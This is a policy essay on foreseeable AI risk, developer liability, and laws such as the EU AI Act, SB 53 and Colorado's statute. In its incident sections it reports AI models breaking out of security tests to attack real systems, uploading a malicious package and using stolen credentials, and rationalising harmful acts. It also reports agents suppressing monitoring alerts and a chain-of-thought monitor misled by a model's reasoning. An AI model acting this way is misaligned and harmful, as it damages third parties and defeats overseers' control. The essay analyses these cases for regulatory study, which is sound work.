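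Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers found the real results highly surprising, according to Owain Evans, who led the work. This is unusually good evidence that the risk was unforeseeable, because they gave their opinions without hindsight. But the risk became foreseeable once the paper came out in February 2025. Any company that fine-tunes models can now test for it, and OpenAI's researchers found later that year that training on a few hundred good examples could reverse the effect.

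The case of Anthropic's models, which broke into real outside systems during security tests, is more mixed. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found a fourth incident in August. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

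Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was targeting was real, but attacked it anyway because it had the same name as the fictional target.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic conceded that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never run a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. But Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had searched for users' credentials, and another had talked itself into fixing prices in a business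 simulation. The company knew that its models could be reckless and could explain away inconvenient evidence, but it had not thought of the situation in which this would do real damage.

When Anthropic later built a simulation of that situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. A developer doesn't need a large budget to find behaviour that common, so Anthropic had missed it because it hadn't thought of the test. The company has now added such tests but thinks other gaps are likely to remain. Two newer models still took harmful actions in about 30% of runs.

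Whether Anthropic could have foreseen the incidents depends on how specifically one describes them. It could have foreseen that a model might attack real systems if a test's isolation failed, but hardly that a model would look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, fail, and register with PyPI through a disposable email address instead.

### How other industries deal with an incomplete list

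Nuclear engineers have worked with incomplete lists of dangers for half a century. To estimate the risk of an accident, they start with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and draw branches for whether each safety system works or fails. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and two independent safety systems each fail once in 100 attempts. All three failures should occur together about once in 10 million years. Engineers estimate the total risk by adding up the figures for every sequence they have identified, so the total leaves out any sequence that nobody has thought of.

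The first large study of this kind appeared in the United States in 1975. Three years later, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that no such analysis could be complete in a mathematical sense. The group still thought the method useful, as long as analysts could show that anything they left out added little to the risk.

The commission calls this problem completeness uncertainty. Analysts can often put an upper limit on the risk from a danger they knowingly left out, but not from one they never imagined. For unimagined dangers, regulators rely on safety margins and on defence in depth, which means using several barriers meant to work whatever the cause of an accident. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. But barriers can fail together.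 At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators.

Both lessons apply to the incidents at Anthropic. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four, even if nobody had predicted what the models would do. Anthropic also found that filters used with one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. But a monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor also classified them as simulated.

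Car makers face a similar difficulty with automated driving, because a car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. Its camera may fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases by sorting driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazards by redesigning the system or limiting where it can drive. They also search for unknown hazards through simulation and road tests, until they have evidence that the remaining risk is below a target they set in advance. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer keeps watching for hazards it missed.

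A company can meet such a standard without a complete list, but gathering the evidence may require a lot of testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in RAND's *Driving to Safety*, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as American drivers. The calculation uses the same 3/*n* rule as repeated model tests, with *n* counting miles instead of tests.

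AI developers would have more trouble setting the target. A mile on ordinary roads is a reasonable unit of exposure for a car, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent, because the mix of requests changes as people find new uses. The method, like drug trials, also works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

### What developers can see after release

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list many ways to place a model on the market, including a chatbot, an application programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model, a copy on a customer's own computers, and a public download. What the developer can learn depends greatly on the method.

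| Type of release | What the developer can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, such as a chatbot | Requests and answers, if it keeps them | The user's real purpose, and what happens to the answers |
| Model licensed to businesses | The customer's identity, and requests that pass through the developer's servers | Most of the customer's product and its users, and nearly everything if the model runs on the customer's computers |
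| Downloadable weights | Download counts, public discussion and published modifications | Nearly all private use |

A company that hosts its model can discover and stop misuse it did not predict. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Such a report cannot show how much misuse the company missed.

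Privacy also limits what a host can see. Many business customers do not want a developer to keep their data, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports on a system that monitors automatically for misuse without retaining data. Automated monitoring can catch patterns the developer already knows, but a developer that keeps nothing cannot go back and look for a pattern it learns about later. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed its fourth break-in, which the company found because it still had the records. It later scanned 481 million transcripts to check for others.

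Large studies of how people use AI show that the most common uses are easy to foresee. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated tools to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, finding information or writing. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. But people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so that share came to about 340 million messages weekly.

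The study covered only consumer accounts. It excluded users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, users who said they were under 18, and banned accounts. It therefore gives little information about business products, children or misuse that OpenAI had already caught.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 included business use, drawing on a million conversations from the company's own app and a million records of API requests, all from November 2025. Even the API records show little about the product that sent a request. A request to summarise a medical record might come from a hospital, an insurer deciding whether to refuse a claim, or a student's project.

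The best evidence on how people use open models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. *State of AI*, its December 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic. Role-play accounted for slightly more than half of the tokens that went to models with downloadable weights, while games and role-play together made up 0.4% of messages in the ChatGPT study. One study counted tokens and the other messages, and OpenRouter attracts an unusual set of users, but the gap is so large that a developer would be unwise to predict the uses of a downloadable model from those of a chatbot. OpenRouter also has no data on the models people run on their own machines.

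### What "reasonably foreseeable" means in law

Under the reasonable-person test, courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew its model might attack real systems could not excuse itself because the attack happened in an unexpected way.

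Two other cases arose from a single fire. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and hot metal from welding on a wharf set it alight. The wharf's owner sued the ship's operator and lost in 1961 because, on the evidence, the operator could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owners of two damaged ships also sued, and won in 1966. They had better evidence that a competent engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

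The wharf's owner had little reason to argue that a fire was foreseeable, since its own workers were doing the welding. So a court's finding that a risk was unforeseeable may partly reflect what the parties chose to prove. The 1966 judgment also means that defendants may not ignore even a small risk that they could remove cheaply. This matters for AI developers because they can often test for a known type of misbehaviour cheaply, as they could have for sycophancy.

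### What the AI Act requires developers to foresee

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a place at a school. The company responsible for a system, called the provider, must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using it as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. After release, the provider must evaluate any other risks that its monitoring reveals. This is a sensible way to deal with an incomplete list of risks, because the provider has to keep adding to it.

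Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers should not have to give a system extra training specifically to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider it. They should describe the danger in the instructions for use. Such a warning may keep an employer from using a hiring tool carelessly, but it won't stop someone who means to do harm.

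None of this binds companies yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), those duties will now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

It may be unclear whether a general-purpose assistant is high-risk, because that depends partly on its intended purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a company that advertised an assistant's ability to rank job applicants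 could not avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding that use in the small print.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone gives a model particular tools and uses it in a particular setting. *Article 25* addresses this by moving responsibility to a new provider. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In that last case, the amended article requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing.

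Under this arrangement, each company must provide the information it is best placed to know. But the original provider has no duty to help if it has "clearly specified" that others should not adapt its system for high-risk use, so the companies least willing to share information can easily avoid doing so. Article 25 is also among the postponed rules. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that real supply chains are often far more complex than the fixed roles in the Act.

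Article 53, by contrast, has applied since August 2, 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. It requires developers to give companies that build on their general-purpose models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, but it does not require them to predict each product. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk, so the developers with the least contact with their users may also owe them the least information.

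### Who answers for a modified model

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding but show how it plans to enforce the law, suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25. California's SB 1047 would have set a similar threshold.

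The Commission's reason is that the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" from such a large modification. This is fair to the original developer, and a modifier can usually calculate whether its modification is that large. If it cannot find out how much computing the original took, it uses a third of the Act's 10^25-operation threshold for models with systemic risk.

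But fine-tuning far below this threshold can also change a model in ways nobody foresaw, as Betley and colleagues found when they fine-tuned GPT-4o. Under the Commission's test, someone who did this to a downloaded model would not become its provider, so only the original developer would have a duty to assess systemic risk, even though it might never hear about the change. The Commission allows for exceptions, as it treats the threshold only as an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It also suggests that when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer might count as the modifier because it controls the weights. This makes sense, since the developer can test the result.

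### How Colorado replaced foreseeable risks with known ones

In 2024, Colorado enacted a broader duty in a law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Developers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from their systems' intended and contracted uses. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the governor and other leaders called for changes as soon as the bill became law, and that legislators later delayed its start until June 30, 2026.

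Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, and Byte Back (2026) attributes the change partly to criticism that the old law was too broad and unclear about how to comply. The new law will apply from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

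The 2024 law would have required developers to describe the "reasonably foreseeable uses" of their systems and any "known or reasonably foreseeable" limitations. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires them to describe "intended uses", "known harmful or inappropriate uses" and "known limitations". A company does not count as a developer if its component ends up in a decision-making system without the company's "actual knowledge". According to Morrison Foerster (2026), developers are also not liable for uses outside the intended or documented ones.

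Like other duties that depend on what a company knows, this one gives developers a reason not to look for problems. The old wording would have covered even a developer that never tested its system for bias, because a reasonable developer would have foreseen that a hiring tool might discriminate. The Colorado General Assembly kept a version of that standard only for system updates. A developer must tell customers about an update if it knows "or reasonably should know" that the update is likely to change the system's results in a way that matters for its intended use.

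## Whether process duties change what companies do

Nobody can foresee everything a model will do, so most AI safety laws require companies to follow a process, such as writing a safety plan, running tests and reporting the results. Critics suspect that such laws produce paperwork without changing companies' behaviour much. AI laws are too new for anyone to know whether the critics are right, but for more than thirty years governments have required other industries to plan for their own risks, and researchers have studied the effects.

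### Planning laws for pollution and food

Regulators usually tell a company which equipment to use or what result to achieve. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, described an alternative where a company must study its own risks, write a plan to reduce them and, under many laws, carry out the plan. They thought this suited industries where companies differ too much for one technical rule and officials cannot easily measure the harm. Frontier AI meets both conditions because its methods change every few months and officials cannot measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

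Massachusetts has one of the best-known planning laws, which requires factories to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not require them to adopt any. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of factories had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state partly credited the law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s. But many New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

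Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at about 31,000 plants, some in the fourteen states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals and the rest in states that did not. The laws reduced reported toxic releases by roughly 30%, and the effect lasted about six years. Companies may have made the cheapest improvements first, leaving fewer to find when they wrote later plans.

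*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* examined similar state and federal programs and also found strong evidence that they affect pollution. Both studies depend on companies' self-reported figures. As the study's working paper points out, closer monitoring can raise or lower those figures, depending on whether regulators can check them. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded that planning can produce good results, but that these are not large or reliable enough for planning to be the main form of environmental protection.

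The evidence from food safety is harder to interpret. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points in their process where they could control contamination and to set a limit for each. A plant that cooks chicken might set a minimum temperature, decide how often to measure it, and say what staff must do with any batch that doesn't reach it.

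Many of the plans were poor. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant had not finished analysing its hazards. Yet Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60% after the rules took effect, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these figures do not control for other causes. An obvious one is that the same rules set limits on Salmonella and officials tested for it, which gave even plants with weak plans a reason to clean up.

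The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. The two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plans. Similarly, Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether an AI company followed its framework.

Fish processors had less supervision. The Food and Drug Administration inspected them once a year and looked at one product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

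### Compliance on paper

In the worst case, process duties produce what legal scholars call cosmetic compliance. Kimberly Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, examined American rules that reduce a company's liability if it has a program for preventing misconduct. She found little evidence that these programs prevented much. Companies can cheaply write a code of conduct and run a training course, and a court can easily verify both. It is harder for the court to see whether managers still reward salespeople who ignore the code.

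The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure what they had to do about it. Many set up equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues, analysed about 1,000 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked. A court could make the same mistake with an AI company if it asked only whether the company's safety framework looked like its rivals'.

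Some internal structures do improve outcomes. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which diversity measures led to more women and Black people in management (*Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, 2006). Diversity training had little effect. Employers made the broadest gains when they made a specific person or committee responsible for the results. This gives some support to the Illinois rule that auditors check whether senior staff have the power to carry out a safety plan.

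The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent for AI, because it requires large online platforms to assess "systemic risks" from their services every year, such as the spread of illegal products and harm to children. The platforms must also reduce these risks and hire an outside auditor. When they published their first reports in late 2024, a coalition of civil society groups objected that many paid too little attention to how platform design, such as recommendation algorithms, contributed to harm. The groups also found little data to show that the safeguards worked.

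Platforms have plenty of data on how people use their services, so they can't blame gaps in their reports on the limits of science. If companies leave out what they can measure, an AI company's short report on dangerous capabilities is weak evidence that there was nothing more to learn.

In July 2025 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that the shopping site Temu had relied on general information about its industry when it should have assessed its own marketplace. The Commission had arranged test purchases, which indicated that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including unsafe baby toys. It could challenge Temu's report because it had evidence that did not come from Temu.

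### What companies have done under SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its effects are hard to separate from what companies were already doing. According to CSIS, the state laws that passed match existing industry practice. The leading companies could therefore comply without changing much, though the law might still stop them from quietly dropping a practice.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) gives an idea of the starting point. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved a great deal without inventing new practices. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a systematic search for unknown risks.

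The other study, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, grades what companies disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the questions. Neither study shows what SB 53 has achieved, but later editions could.

The first public accusation that a company had broken the law came in February 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

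*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts.

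Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI interpreted its framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model had an ability that the company could not measure properly, and it left them out because it lacked good evidence. When Anthropic was similarly unsure about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, it added safeguards. Each company interpreted its own rules, and SB 53 does not specify what a company should do when in doubt. SB 53 also allows companies to rewrite their frameworks, so OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by doing so before the release.

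*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, describes other cases from the accuser's side. Google had promised to run new safety evaluations when an update made a model materially better. In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, then said Google had run additional ones that confirmed the update was safe. If it had, Google may have kept its promise, but outsiders could not check.

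Even a precise promise can fail, as an earlier case shows. In August 2025 xAI's framework set a limit of 50% on a test of how often a model lies. One week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to such models. A later xAI model scored 49%. That may reflect real progress, or the company may have trained the model until it just passed. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a company could still argue today that its framework does not cover a particular model.

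Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the best evidence that the law itself changed a company's behaviour, and the change was for the worse. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic could then be fined for violating the framework, while the more detailed policy remained voluntary. However, SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers what a company claims about its voluntary policies.

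OpenAI has also changed its public position. It had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it argued that the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). This came a month after the Hugging Face break-in, and an expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

### Who checks

SB 53's supporters describe their approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices, while government bodies check what the companies claim. So far, California has relied on trust much more than on verification. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that it contained no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.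 The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began in roughly this way, when a private group read OpenAI's documents.

The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom moved in this direction in September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks and on auditors who work inside the companies (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One other California law licenses AI auditors and another requires them to register, but neither requires developers to hire one.

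For now, California's main tool is to investigate after something has gone wrong. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without necessary safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

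California could have brought both of those claims before SB 53 existed. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If this is true, even an official with a subpoena had trouble finding out what happened, and it will be harder for someone with only a published summary.

### Duties that discourage looking

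Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own findings against it. Boone reports that the complaint cites the company's October disclosure that AI agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. It also cites an OpenAI research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta may be right to rely on this evidence, and it would be strange if a company could protect itself from a lawsuit by publishing its failures. But a lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it is safer not to do the research.

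Coglianese and Lazer worked out when a company has a reason to avoid studying its own risks. In a simplified version of their model, the company considers what it expects to gain from acting on a study, E(*M*), the cost of the study, *C*, and the penalty it expects for skipping it, *P*. It does the study if

E(*M*) − *C* > −*P*

Suppose a study has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the company. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will do the study if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study will reveal a hazard that a regulator will force the company to fix for $2 million. The expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000, so the company will not do the study even if it is free. If the study costs $50,000, the company will do it only if the expected penalty for skipping it is more than $150,000.

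The sums are much larger in AI. If a test has a 10% chance of triggering safeguards and delays that cost $500 million, the expected cost of running it is $50 million, while SB 53's highest fine is $1 million per violation. Companies run such tests anyway, so money is not their only motive, but a law should not depend on companies continuing to act against their financial interest.

The effect of a duty depends on whether it applies to what a company knows or to what it should have found out. A law that requires action only on known dangers, as Colorado's new law largely does, gives a company an incentive not to look for them. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that a regulator who wants companies to act on their findings must also require them to investigate, or at least to make their planning transparent.

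A company under a process duty may still investigate badly or interpret the results too favorably. Anthropic's old policy addressed the first problem by making the company treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, so it gained nothing by skipping a test, but the second problem remained. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative might have been a very costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this incentive among the company's reasons for replacing the policy in February 2026, and notes that the incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk.

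A rule considered for the EU's code of practice would have required the safety reports that companies use internally to be identical to the ones they send to regulators, so that a company could not tell its managers one thing and the government another. In a note to the second draft, published by the European Commission, the drafters explained that they had dropped the rule partly because legal departments might respond by restricting staff research into risks.

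They were probably right to drop it. An engineer who suspects that a model is hiding an ability needs to be able to write this down before having proof, and won't if a lawyer must approve every sentence. The drawback is that a regulator may never see these early doubts. Governments have made a similar compromise in environmental law by assuring companies that they will generally not use the companies' own audits to penalise them.

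### How far the comparison with AI goes

The planning laws worked best where companies had a reason to take the plan seriously. Factories often saved money by using fewer toxic chemicals, and officials tested meat plants for Salmonella. Both reasons were weaker for the fish processors, and an inspector visited them only once a year.

AI companies, too, sometimes save money by finding dangers. Customers do not want a coding assistant that ignores instructions, so a developer that finds and fixes this behaviour has a better product. The incentives are worse for dangerous capabilities. A model that is good at finding security flaws in other people's software is also good at finding them in the customer's own, and developers can charge for that ability.

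Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a government could read all of their frameworks. By comparison, one American rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, far too many for officials to study every plan closely. A government could even require approval in advance, as Canada does for the safety plans of fish processors. It would have to hire people who can tell a good framework from a bad one, which the US Department of Agriculture failed to do for meat.

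Safety plans are harder to test and correct at AI companies than at meat plants. A meat plant may run the same production line for years, so officials can take samples, see whether the plan is working and have it corrected. AI companies release several models a year, and each may need a different plan. It is also hard to tell whether a plan for preventing a biological attack is working, because usually no attack will happen even if the plan is bad.

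Officials can instead test the models. AISI's simulations, for example, revealed misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test had not. If officials easily find an ability that a developer said it had looked for and not found, they have good reason to ask how hard the developer looked.

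## How to write a duty that is achievable and still binds

A regulator that learns a model has an ability its developer missed still has to decide whether the developer broke the law. Suppose three companies release similar models in the same month, and each reports that it found no dangerous hacking ability. Six months later, outside researchers show that all three models can take over a water plant's control system.

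The first company, Arden, had tested for five weeks with every method its engineers could find. The researchers did better by using scaffolding that did not exist when Arden released its model. Bexley had tested for one afternoon, with a token budget too small for the model to finish the longer attacks, though nobody there meant to hide anything. At Calder, an engineer had noticed the model probing a test network in a worrying way and proposed a set of tests that would have cost $10,000. Her manager refused because a bad result would have delayed the release.

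A good duty would put Bexley and Calder in breach but not Arden. It would also let a regulator tell them apart before anyone discovers what the models can do.

The early draft of the EU's code would have required developers to "fully elicit the capabilities of a model". If a court reads this as a duty of result, the duty is not achievable and does not bind. All three companies are in breach, and Arden's five weeks of work make no difference. The regulator needs only the researchers' discovery to prove its case, but it has no case against anyone without that discovery.

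The simplest fix is to require suitable effort. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that a testing duty in its most abstract form would require companies to use "adequate methods for empirically testing the properties of their systems". They would keep the rules on elicitation abstract even in technical standards, because a company's own staff know best which techniques work on its model and detailed rules would soon be out of date. They think the rules on what companies report can already be quite specific.

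Arden would meet a standard of "adequate" testing, and the other two would probably fail it. But Bexley could hire an expert to testify that its testing was adequate, perhaps noting that many companies use similar budgets. Schuett and colleagues rely on close oversight to settle such disputes, and they want governments to urgently build the expertise this requires. Until they have it, regulators need a firmer standard than "adequate".

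### An effort benchmark that the industry does not set

Bexley's defence, that others do the same, failed in a well-known American case about tugboats. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and a prudent captain who heard the evening forecast would have sheltered. Neither captain heard it, because their personal radios did not work. Four other tows had already sheltered, partly because of the morning forecast, though it was milder than the evening one.

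In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one company equipped its tugs with them. A suitable radio was cheap, and Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts "must in the end say what is required".

That principle was broader than the case needed. Hand acknowledged that there was no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not. The decision therefore most firmly supports a narrower rule. If one developer already uses a cheap and effective testing method, its rivals cannot excuse themselves by pointing to the companies that don't. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the case to AI and argues that a developer has a duty to act on its safety logs and risk assessments, the kind of warning that Calder had and ignored.

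A developer judged in this way may learn what the law required only after something has gone wrong. British safety law offers a more predictable test and places the burden of proof on the company. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of underground roads secure. According to a case summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr (2017), the duty was absolute, and an owner could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

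In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained what that meant. The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take, and could omit the precaution only if there was "a gross disproportion between them". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this test. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. The test may be less settled than this guidance suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim and predates the 1974 Act under which HSE now prosecutes.

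The gross disproportion test would require more AI testing than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. A strictly liable developer would not pay $3 million for tests that would prevent $2 million of expected harm. Under *Edwards*, it would probably have to run them, because $3 million is not grossly more than $2 million. It could refuse to spend $300 million for the same benefit.

The risk is hard to estimate. A mine owner can inspect the roof, but an AI company that has barely tested its model may honestly believe the risk is low, so its own neglect would help it avoid further tests. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the company to assume that its model has the dangerous ability until it has good evidence otherwise.

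*The T.J. Hooper* and the British guidance differ on what should happen when only a few companies take a precaution. Judge Hand was willing to hold the others to the higher standard, while HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce that standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. HSE's approach lets companies know in advance what will be enforced, but in a field that changes every few months it could excuse a whole industry for too long.

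A reasonable compromise is for the regulator to publish a list of elicitation methods and update it often. A developer would have to use the listed methods, or equally good ones, unless it proved the cost was grossly disproportionate. It would also have to use any better method it already knew about. Arden could meet this duty because it wouldn't have to know about methods its rivals kept secret.

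Companies could still run every listed method badly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that compliance with rules of this kind "tends to become a binary tick-box activity". The list therefore also needs a minimum level of effort. That level is better measured against what a likely attacker could manage, as in the EU code, than in hours worked. Companies would also lobby to keep expensive methods off the list, so the regulator should be able to add methods without their consent.

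### Reports that show how hard a company looked

The statement "We found no dangerous ability" was true for all three companies but gave the regulator almost no information. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should publish a capability result as a lower bound and disclose the test conditions. Bexley would then have had to write something like "With 2 million tokens per attempt and no fine-tuning, the model completed 4 of 30 attacks."

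Their own experiment shows why the conditions matter. The researchers planted nine security flaws in a program and had a very small model look for them using software they had built by hand. Together, the model and the software found all nine. Without the hand-built software, the model pointed to two of the flaws and could not trigger any. The researchers had refined their software on the same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other programs. A report that gave either score without describing the set-up would have misled readers.

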